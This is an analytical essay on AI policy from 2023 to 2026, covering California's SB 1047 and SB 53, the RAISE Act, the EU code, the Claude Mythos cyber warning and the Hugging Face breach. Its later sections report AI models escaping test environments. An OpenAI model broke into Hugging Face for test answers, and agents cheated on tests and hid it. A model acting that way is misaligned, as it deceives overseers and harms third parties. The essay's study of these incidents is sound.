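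She also objected that the bill depended on technical standards that did not exist yet, and she feared that developers would stop releasing open-source models if they were liable for what strangers did with them. Wiener replied that companies had already promised much of the testing and that the requirement to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies in the developer's possession.

Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement a year earlier, so their companies' opposition gave anyone who already doubted the signatories' sincerity another reason to doubt it.

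Companies also fought bills unrelated to extinction. Wiener noted that several of SB 1047's opponents also opposed some of California's other AI bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination. One of those bills, on discrimination by automated decision tools, failed in the legislature that August.

### The governor's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Earlier that month he had asked at a conference which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said he could not solve everything. He had evidently heard the argument Lofgren and Ng were making, and in his veto message he also asked for regulation based on evidence.

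But Newsom's veto message doesn't suggest that he had stopped believing in misuse risks. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He praised the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and noted that his own agencies were studying AI threats to critical infrastructure. He had also just signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks".

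California Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 regulated models by size and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. If he was right, the bill did too little about misuse, since a small model trained on biological data might help a terrorist more than a large chatbot would.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been his real ones. His message began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had warned that companies might leave the state and that Nancy Pelosi, one of the most powerful Democrats in Congress, had urged him not to sign. Concern about jobs, investment and party allies could explain the veto even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

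The veto blocked several protections against misuse. Developers would have had to secure their models against theft, including by sophisticated state hackers, and hire outside auditors every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers intended to train such a model. Most of these rules would also have helped guard against loss of control.

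### A weaker bill with a clause on control

Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. Legislative staff called it "much narrower than its predecessor" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the text.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
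|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Creation or use that causes mass casualties | Expert-level help in making or releasing one |
| Hacking | A model attacks critical infrastructure or gives precise instructions for an attack | A model carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Serious crimes by a model under limited supervision | Similar crimes with no meaningful oversight, and any model that evades its developer's or user's control |
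| Minimum scale of harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage for hacking and crimes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Main duty | Test for dangers, take reasonable care, don't release a model that is too risky | Publish a safety framework and report on each new model |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
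| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |

The second bill gave loss of control its own clause and listed it in the findings beside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. The committee's staff cited the 2023 extinction statement in their analysis as a sign of how seriously experts took the danger. If fear of seeming to believe in science fiction had shaped the bill, legislators would probably have removed loss of control first.

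SB 53 covers ordinary hacking less fully than attacks by AI acting on its own. SB 1047 would have covered a criminal who used a model's instructions to attack a power company, but under SB 53 a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. In the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, the hackers chose the targets and approved the main steps, so even if they had caused a billion dollars of damage, lawyers could have argued about whether the law applied. Legislators probably did not intend this difference, since they were cutting duties and narrowing definitions throughout the bill to satisfy opponents.

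The people recommending action had changed too. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report, and SB 53 drew on it. One of the group's three leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047 and was hard to dismiss as a doomer. The law's supporters also emphasized misuse. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom said the law would protect "public safety, cybersecurity, and national security". AP's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025) described it as a way to stop people from building a bioweapon or shutting down a bank system.

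This fits the view of Soares's friend, who thought a less controversial version of SB 1047 might have become law. But it doesn't show that extinction talk made SB 1047 controversial. SB 53 required far less of companies, and that alone could explain why Anthropic supported it and the governor signed it.

### New York and Brussels

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). She agreed to sign only after legislators accepted a rewrite that brought the act close to California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported the complaint that she had acted for wealthy AI developers.

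The rewritten definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's, so it also covers weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. The rewrite reduced these to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The bargaining weakened the penalties, but the law still covers both misuse and autonomous AI risks.

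In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies that make general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. The act's preamble repeats Bletchley's phrase about misuse and control almost word for word. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Companies that follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

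Most of the leading American developers signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, accepting the rules on hacking and loss of control but not those on copyright and transparency.

Yoshua Bengio's career in these years is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether extinction warnings damage credibility with officials. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction. After Bletchley, governments chose him to lead the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and the Commission made him one of the experts who led drafting of the code. California's legislative staff relied on his report to explain the danger of hacking. His warnings evidently did not disqualify him, but officials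 also knew him as one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and a campaigner without that record might have fared worse.

### From safety to security

The political mood changed in early 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, ending the requirement to report tests for loss of control as well as for weapons and hacking. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also advised governments to be suspicious when large companies asked for safety regulation, because it might protect those companies from competitors.

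Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but told the center to assess demonstrable risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

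One reading is that extinction talk had discredited the whole subject. Vance's contempt for "safety" seems to be a reaction to years of warnings, and he was suspicious of companies' motives before he became vice president. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, he worried that chief executives who described terrible dangers and asked for regulation were seeking an advantage over smaller rivals. If officials like him had dismissed every warning from those executives, extinction talk would have hurt misuse policy by bringing about the end of Biden's reporting rules. The renaming could then be an attempt to rescue work on weapons and hacking by separating it from the word "safety", which had become an embarrassment.

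The other reading is that misuse kept its support, and that a change of government and pressure from industry explain the rest. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Much of Vance's speech was about European regulation, censorship and ideological bias, and by "safety" he seems to have meant these at least as much as extinction. The government Britain elected in 2024 wanted investment from American technology companies and good relations with Washington. It declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration partly because it thought the text did too little about national security, which suggests it still believed in AI threats.

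The institutes' later work supports the second reading. Britain's institute set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, kept studying loss of control, and in July 2025 announced a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human direction. The same month, Trump's AI Action Plan called for the American center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for research on AI control. The British government explicitly gave up only bias and free speech. Critics had feared in 2023 that talk of extinction would push bias aside, but Britain dropped it in favor of security, which is much closer to misuse.

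The evidence is more mixed in the United States, where work on misuse continued but the legal duty to report did not. The loss of that duty doesn't show that officials stopped believing the companies' warnings. They could take the threat from hackers seriously and still reject a rule because the companies that would have to follow it opposed it.

### Other differences between the cases

It is hard to tell whether Governor Newsom signed SB 53 because its supporters emphasized catastrophe less than they had for SB 1047, which the same senator wrote. Legislators had also removed the duties that companies disliked most, Newsom could cite a report by his own experts, and AI models had become better at hacking by then. Any one of these might have been enough to persuade him to sign. Britain and the United States are no easier to compare, because both had changed governments and Britain was reacting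 to the United States.

These cases rule out the strongest version of the critics' claim. Bletchley, California, New York and the EU all included misuse in official texts after the extinction warnings began, so the warnings did not stop governments from recognizing misuse as a risk. It is unclear from these cases whether governments would have passed stronger rules against hacking if nobody had warned of extinction.

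Congress had a bill about misuse alone, which is a better comparison. In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators outlined a plan for federal oversight of the most powerful models, covering biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats but not loss of control. Romney, a Republican, was not a typical campaigner on AI catastrophe. The senators introduced a bill that December, and it died without a vote when the session ended a few weeks later. That was too little time for a fair test, but omitting loss of control had not won the plan much support in the preceding eight months either.

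Congress did act on another kind of misuse. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Only two members of the House voted against it. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude pictures of her, campaigned for the law. Romney's bill concerned disasters that had not happened yet, so it had no victims to campaign for it, a disadvantage it would have faced even if nobody had warned of extinction.

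## The Claude Mythos cyber warning of April 2026

Between 2023 and 2025, the same people usually warned governments about both loss of control and misuse, so it is hard to tell whether one warning made the other less credible. In April 2026, Anthropic issued a specific warning about hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already well known for saying that humanity might lose control of AI, and officials had to decide within days how much to trust the company's warning. This is the closest thing to a test of the critics' claim, but it has no control group, because no company without Anthropic's reputation issued the same warning at the same time.

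### What Anthropic said it had found

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

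Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and warned that the damage could be severe. It gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix their code first. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

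Outsiders could check some of this at once. Developers had already patched the three flaws above, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) gave technical details. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had them in April, but a hash can't show that a flaw is serious. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

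### The discount

David Sacks, the investor who advises Trump on technology, said the world had no choice but to take the cyber threat from Mythos seriously. He added that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics", according to The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells*. Tangermann's *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic* quotes a post in which Sacks said a growing number of people wondered whether Anthropic was the industry's "boy who cried wolf". If the threats didn't materialize, he wrote, the company would have "a serious credibility problem".

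Sacks distrusted Anthropic but still believed the danger was real. His test of the warning was also poor, because the threats would not materialize if Anthropic's precaution worked.

Other critics were less willing to take Anthropic's word for the danger. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI competes with Anthropic, called the approach fear-based marketing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the announcement "a marketing post" and wanted Anthropic to disclose enough for others to verify its claims. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* noted that people had reviewed only 198 of the "thousands" of flaws.

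At a conference in San Francisco that week, Alex Stamos, a security executive, acknowledged that hacking by AI agents was a real threat. But he likened Anthropic's "marketing schtick" to announcing the nuclear bomb in a *Calvin and Hobbes* cartoon, according to the same article in The Star. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) instead called Anthropic's conduct public-spirited.

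Most of these objections held that a company gains customers and prestige by frightening people. Psychologists have long studied this kind of suspicion about motives, and it doesn't depend on anything Anthropic had said about extinction. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended reading every company's model releases as advertising, so distrust of Anthropic's claims wasn't limited to people who found the idea of extinction absurd.

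Willison (2026) quotes Amodei in August denying that AI leaders' warnings were the main cause of the public's negative view of AI. Amodei instead blamed decades of distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. He has an interest in that explanation, but it fits the polls, in which Americans distrusted nearly everyone on AI.

### Wolves that had come before

Accusations of crying wolf often begin with GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper describing the model.

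OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. By then two graduate students had built a comparable model. In November the company released the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Many researchers had treated the delay as a publicity stunt from the start, and the uneventful release seemed to prove them right. Defenders replied that OpenAI had called the delay an experiment in cautious release, and that a norm of caution has to start before a model is dangerous.

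OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 concerned misuse, and people called it hype four years before the one-sentence statement on extinction, so that skepticism is hard to blame on extinction talk. Outsiders could also verify more of the Mythos warning, because the developers of a web browser can confirm a flaw in their own code, while nobody could measure in advance how much harm GPT-2's fake paragraphs would do.

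The Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) collected more recent examples of Anthropic "crying wolf". Amodei had warned that AI could halve the number of entry-level white-collar jobs, but the article cited a study finding that companies investing in AI were hiring. It conceded that those companies may already have been growing. Amodei had also compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and the article responded that Chinese executives had credited earlier export controls with helping their industry.

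Only one of the newspaper's examples comes near loss of control, a January essay in which Amodei wrote that humanity might "succumb to slavery and destruction" if it failed the test that AI posed. Even the critics who accused Anthropic of crying wolf mostly had other warnings in mind, so dropping the talk of extinction would have removed only one example from their list.

### Bankers at the Treasury

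On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted to ensure the banks knew the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Many of the executives were already in town for a meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the gathering and its purpose on Fox News.

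Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government before it released Claude Mythos to anyone outside the company, an Anthropic official said in The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026). Dean Ball, who co-wrote Trump's AI Action Plan, said in the same article that people in the administration were realizing that AI had not plateaued, contrary to what some officials had predicted the summer before. The Mythos warning changed those officials' minds after years of alarming forecasts from Anthropic had not.

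Officials were also feuding with Anthropic. In late February Amodei had refused to let the military use the company's models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the administration had responded by labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which forced defense contractors to drop it. Tangermann reported that the label was still in place when the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called Mythos a "separate national security moment". Michael took the company's warning seriously while still treating the company as untrustworthy.

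The White House was then more cautious than Anthropic. When the company proposed giving about 70 more organizations access, officials objected on security grounds. One source said officials were also concerned that wider use would leave the government too little computing power, which Anthropic denied. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 new organizations, after several weeks of work with the government and others.

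### An order postponed, then signed

By early May the White House was considering rules for the release of new models. Hassett suggested licensing them much as regulators approve new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The result was a voluntary review. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support.

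Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had spoken with him since the previous evening. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, the industry's campaign succeeded because it appealed to officials who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

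One remark about that day directly supports the critics of extinction talk. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) called the order unnecessary and "just something doomers wanted". The draft covered software flaws, hospitals and banks, but this person dismissed it by associating it with people who predict the end of the world. Extinction warnings seem to have reduced support for a measure against misuse.

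The same source gave a different main reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks reportedly told him that a voluntary review would become a license in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. None of these objections depends on whether Anthropic was telling the truth about Mythos. Musk, one of the callers, has often warned of extinction himself, so he can hardly have objected to the order because doomers liked it.

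Trump signed the order 12 days later. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describe the text as nearly identical to the shelved draft. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions and found two notable changes, both in the section on new models.

| | Draft of 21 May | Order signed on 2 June |
|---|---|---|
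| Government review of a new model | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's part in consultations | Through the head of its standards institute | Through the secretary of commerce |
| Compulsory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Some in the industry had wanted 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works for BGR, wrote in the firm's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks might have won the battle over delay but "lost the war". That seems right if one compares the two texts. The larger retreat, from drug-style licensing to a voluntary scheme, came before Sacks made his call, and the reason Wiles gave for it concerned favoring companies rather than whether to believe them.

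The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals almost entirely with misuse. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen their own defenses and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. They had 60 days to devise a classified test of models' hacking ability, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models count as "covered". The attorney general was to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

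The 30-day period ends when a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, not when the public can use it, although some press reports confused the two. The order does not set how long those partners then have to repair their software. Cutting the period from 90 days to 30 therefore shortened the government's examination but left the partners' repair time as uncertain as before.

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, thought even the May draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. They argued that, under this administration, frontier AI policy would ask for voluntary cooperation at most. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw a fundamental change from the earlier hands-off policy. The two judgments are compatible, and both are evidence against a large loss of credibility. An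 administration that had scrapped Biden's reporting rules on its first day was now asking to see models early, chiefly because of a warning from a company it had blacklisted.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. Safeguards passed questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Three days later, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around those safeguards. The government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a restricted model released at the same time. Anthropic found the rule too complicated to apply customer by customer, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The White House lifted the restrictions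 on 30 June.

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the administration had in effect shut down a product. Officials would hardly have gone further than Anthropic did if they had discounted the danger because the company kept talking about it. But the Stimson Center's analysis raises the possibility that they were also punishing Anthropic for defying the Pentagon. Officials who distrust a company may restrict it rather than ignore its warning, especially when it has just told them that its own product is dangerous.

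The trigger was also a specific finding from Amazon, not another statement from Anthropic. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and a major investor in Anthropic, so it had no evident reason to embarrass the company. Officials could presumably have asked for a demonstration, but public accounts don't show whether they did or why they were satisfied 18 days later.

### How the warning held up

Anthropic had claimed that the model was much better than earlier ones at both finding and exploiting flaws, and that the consequences could be severe if others gained similar abilities. Some of these claims have held up better than others.

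**Exploiting flaws.** The strongest early evidence came from the British government. AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests in which researchers directed the model to attack simulated networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones," copies a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. No earlier model had finished it. A second, "Cooling Tower," involves industrial control equipment. The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported the results in AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

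| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5, from OpenAI | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

No defenders monitored the simulated networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target. But its evaluators were government employees with no product to sell, and they confirmed that the model was a step beyond its predecessors.

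The table also explains some of the argument over hype. Skeptics observed that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos, yet launching GPT-5.5 brought no catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that some of those comparisons used the early version of Mythos. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and estimated that the version given to Anthropic's partners was seven months ahead of the existing trend (range: three to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

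The case is weaker for finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. That could reflect a better model or just a great deal of money and effort spent on looking, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

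The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, had already run several AI tools over their code. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. Other users were more impressed, but Epoch concluded that the model's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter.

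Mythos labeled 6,202 flaws as serious in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them, far more than the 198 cases examined earlier. About 91% were real, and 62% were both real and as serious as the model had estimated. If the rest are similar, Mythos found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in those projects, so the April announcement's "thousands" was accurate. But a reader of that announcement would not have guessed that more than a third of the checked "serious" ratings were too high or wrong.

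The May reassessment was harshest on the warning of severe consequences. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted security professionals who thought officials had overreacted. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought what was known about its use in the field did not justify the response. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, said that most threats still didn't involve AI, and that ransomware gangs already finished some attacks in under an hour. A researcher with early access said that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more bugs than people could fix.

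Anthropic's own figures support that last point. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. The warning stressed the discovery of flaws, which was getting easier, and drew less attention to the shortage of people to repair them. The Stimson Center's analysts made a related complaint that officials were absorbed in deciding who could use Mythos while the administration proposed cutting the budget of its main civilian cybersecurity agency by $700 million. If they are right, a warning about misuse was distracting officials from the ordinary defenses against it.

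Still, some evidence against the doubters came from outside Anthropic. On 11 May, Google announced that a major cybercrime group had used AI to discover a previously unknown software flaw and planned to exploit it on a mass scale, the first known case of its kind.

By July, opinion on Mythos was still divided, even among people who had used it. A security expert with access through Project Glasswing told the Washington Examiner that some of Anthropic's public statements were exaggerated, and that the model was simply better at coding tasks than its predecessors. Anthropic replied by citing the 10,000 serious flaws that it and its partners had found, including 271 that Mozilla had fixed in one version of Firefox. In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models, including a later Mythos, to qualifying security professionals in general, but it still restricted who could use them for hacking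 work.

The warning was partly borne out. Outside tests confirmed the jump in ability, at least for exploits. The severe fallout had not arrived by the summer, but that is weak evidence either way because the model's release was restricted.

### What persuaded officials

Evidence that an audience can verify narrows the gap between trusted and distrusted speakers, but it wasn't decisive here, because officials didn't wait for it. Bessent and Powell met the bankers before the British tests came out and weeks before outside firms had checked the open-source flaws in bulk. On 7 April they had private briefings and a handful of patched examples, so they weren't acting only on evidence they had verified.

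Anthropic's reputation is also an unlikely explanation, given the feud. Others are more plausible. Anthropic had held back a product, which is unusual for a company that only wants publicity, though critics would answer that the publicity was worth more than the sales. Apple, Google and Microsoft had agreed to search their own code with the model, and Google competes with Anthropic. An official who trusted none of Anthropic's statements could still ask why a competitor had joined. Officials could also warn a roomful of bankers in an afternoon, so it was sensible to do so even if they thought the company was probably exaggerating.

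More demanding measures came later and met more resistance, as one would expect if people only moderately believed the warning. But there was also more evidence by then. The order was signed after the British tests, the review of the open-source flaws and Google's announcement, though its drafters haven't said which of these, if any, influenced them.

Security professionals, who were best able to check the claims, were more skeptical than officials, who were least able to. A theory of credibility would not predict this. Evans called it a "communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". The professionals' objections were mostly technical, about patching, false alarms and what attackers can already do, and seldom about Amodei's views on the fate of humanity.

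A company with no history of extinction warnings might have won more, perhaps a 90-day or compulsory review. OpenAI is the nearest comparison, but a poor one, since Altman also signed the extinction statement. Kahn noted that the government scrutinized the expansion of OpenAI's program for GPT-5.5 less closely than Anthropic's, though the two models had similar abilities. Officials may have taken the danger of Anthropic's model more seriously because Anthropic had stressed it more, or they may have been harder on Anthropic because they disliked the company.

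### A hacking tool or a model out of control

Verma and Tkeshelashvili treat Mythos as a warning about loss of control partly because an early version escaped a restricted environment. A researcher had told it to try, but it then posted details of the method on public websites without being asked.

The incident meets only half the definition of loss of control, because the model went beyond its operators' intentions but they could still stop it. The incident matters because of the skill the model showed. Breaking into a bank's network takes much the same skill as breaking out of a laboratory's, so a warning that a model hacks better than most experts is evidence about both misuse and loss of control.

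Much of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous." Anthropic said Mythos had worked "entirely autonomously" to find nearly all the flaws it identified, and the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described models that could run complex cyber operations "with minimal human input". Both phrases mean that the model needs little help once someone has given it a goal. The British testers said they had "explicitly directed" it and given it network access. Their tests did not examine whether it would pursue goals nobody had given it.

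The executive order ignored the distinction between misuse and loss of control. Under its classified test, the NSA measures how well a model can hack, and a model that hacks well would get the same designation whether or not it obeys its operators. Cameron described the order as a safeguard against "potential rogue AI actors", but its text has no provision for a model that acts against its operators' wishes. Someone concerned mainly with loss of control could reasonably complain that the review overlooks that risk.

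A strategist might argue that the order survived because it left out a clause on escaping AI. One insider had already dismissed a text about hospitals and software patches as a doomers' project, and such a clause would have given opponents an easier target. That is a guess about Washington in May 2026, and California had kept such a clause in SB 53 the year before, which the governor signed.

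## The Hugging Face breach and the extinction warnings of autumn 2026

The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 had no provision for models that act against their operators' wishes. Seven weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had acted against its wishes and broken into another company. In September, researchers and executives at AI companies warned that AI might kill everyone. If extinction warnings undermine warnings about misuse, one would expect officials to have become less willing to act against hackers that autumn. They mostly did not, but the breach and the extinction warnings came so close together that it is hard to tell what effect each had.

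### A break-in that nobody ordered

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an unusually automated attacker had broken into its systems. It had already reported the break-in to the police but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models. The company had been testing how well they could hack and had reduced their usual refusals to do dangerous work for the test. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face's security staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion.

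Chris Painter gave more details at a Senate hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Painter is the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped investigate the breach. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it.

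The breach is evidence about loss of control, because the models chose a target that nobody had given them. It was not misuse, since nobody used AI to harm Hugging Face on purpose, but it is strong evidence about misuse, because criminals with the same models and the same reduced refusals could presumably have ordered the same attack.

Whether OpenAI really lost control is less clear. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who argues that OpenAI's staff could have switched the models off at any time if they had been paying attention. Staff did have that ability, but Painter's testimony weakens the argument because the agents were trying to hide what they were doing, and staff couldn't stop what they didn't know about. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump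 admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that hundreds of such incidents, and possibly tens of thousands, may have escaped the staff's notice for months. If so, OpenAI could not reliably stop its models, and the breach comes closer to a true loss of control than it seemed to in July.

### Rogue AI or poor security

Early accounts treated the breach as a hacking story. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) stressed models' growing ability to carry out cyber operations, particularly without safeguards. Within three days the emphasis had changed. In Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), observers describe the breach as the first real-world case of something researchers had long worried about. By 2 August, CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls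 last month's hack* (2026) was describing the model as having "gone rogue".

OpenAI later accepted both descriptions. In its technical report of 26 August, the company blamed a systemic failure of security and of alignment, according to Otto (2026) in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Alignment is the work of making models pursue the goals people intend.

Many security professionals disliked the word "rogue." SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* objects that a human had assigned the models their task. Katie Barnett, a director at the security firm Toro Solutions, told the magazine that the attack relied on weaknesses security teams deal with every day, such as vulnerable software and exposed credentials. The difference was its speed. Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, similarly said in September that AI had revealed long-standing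 security problems rather than created new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*).

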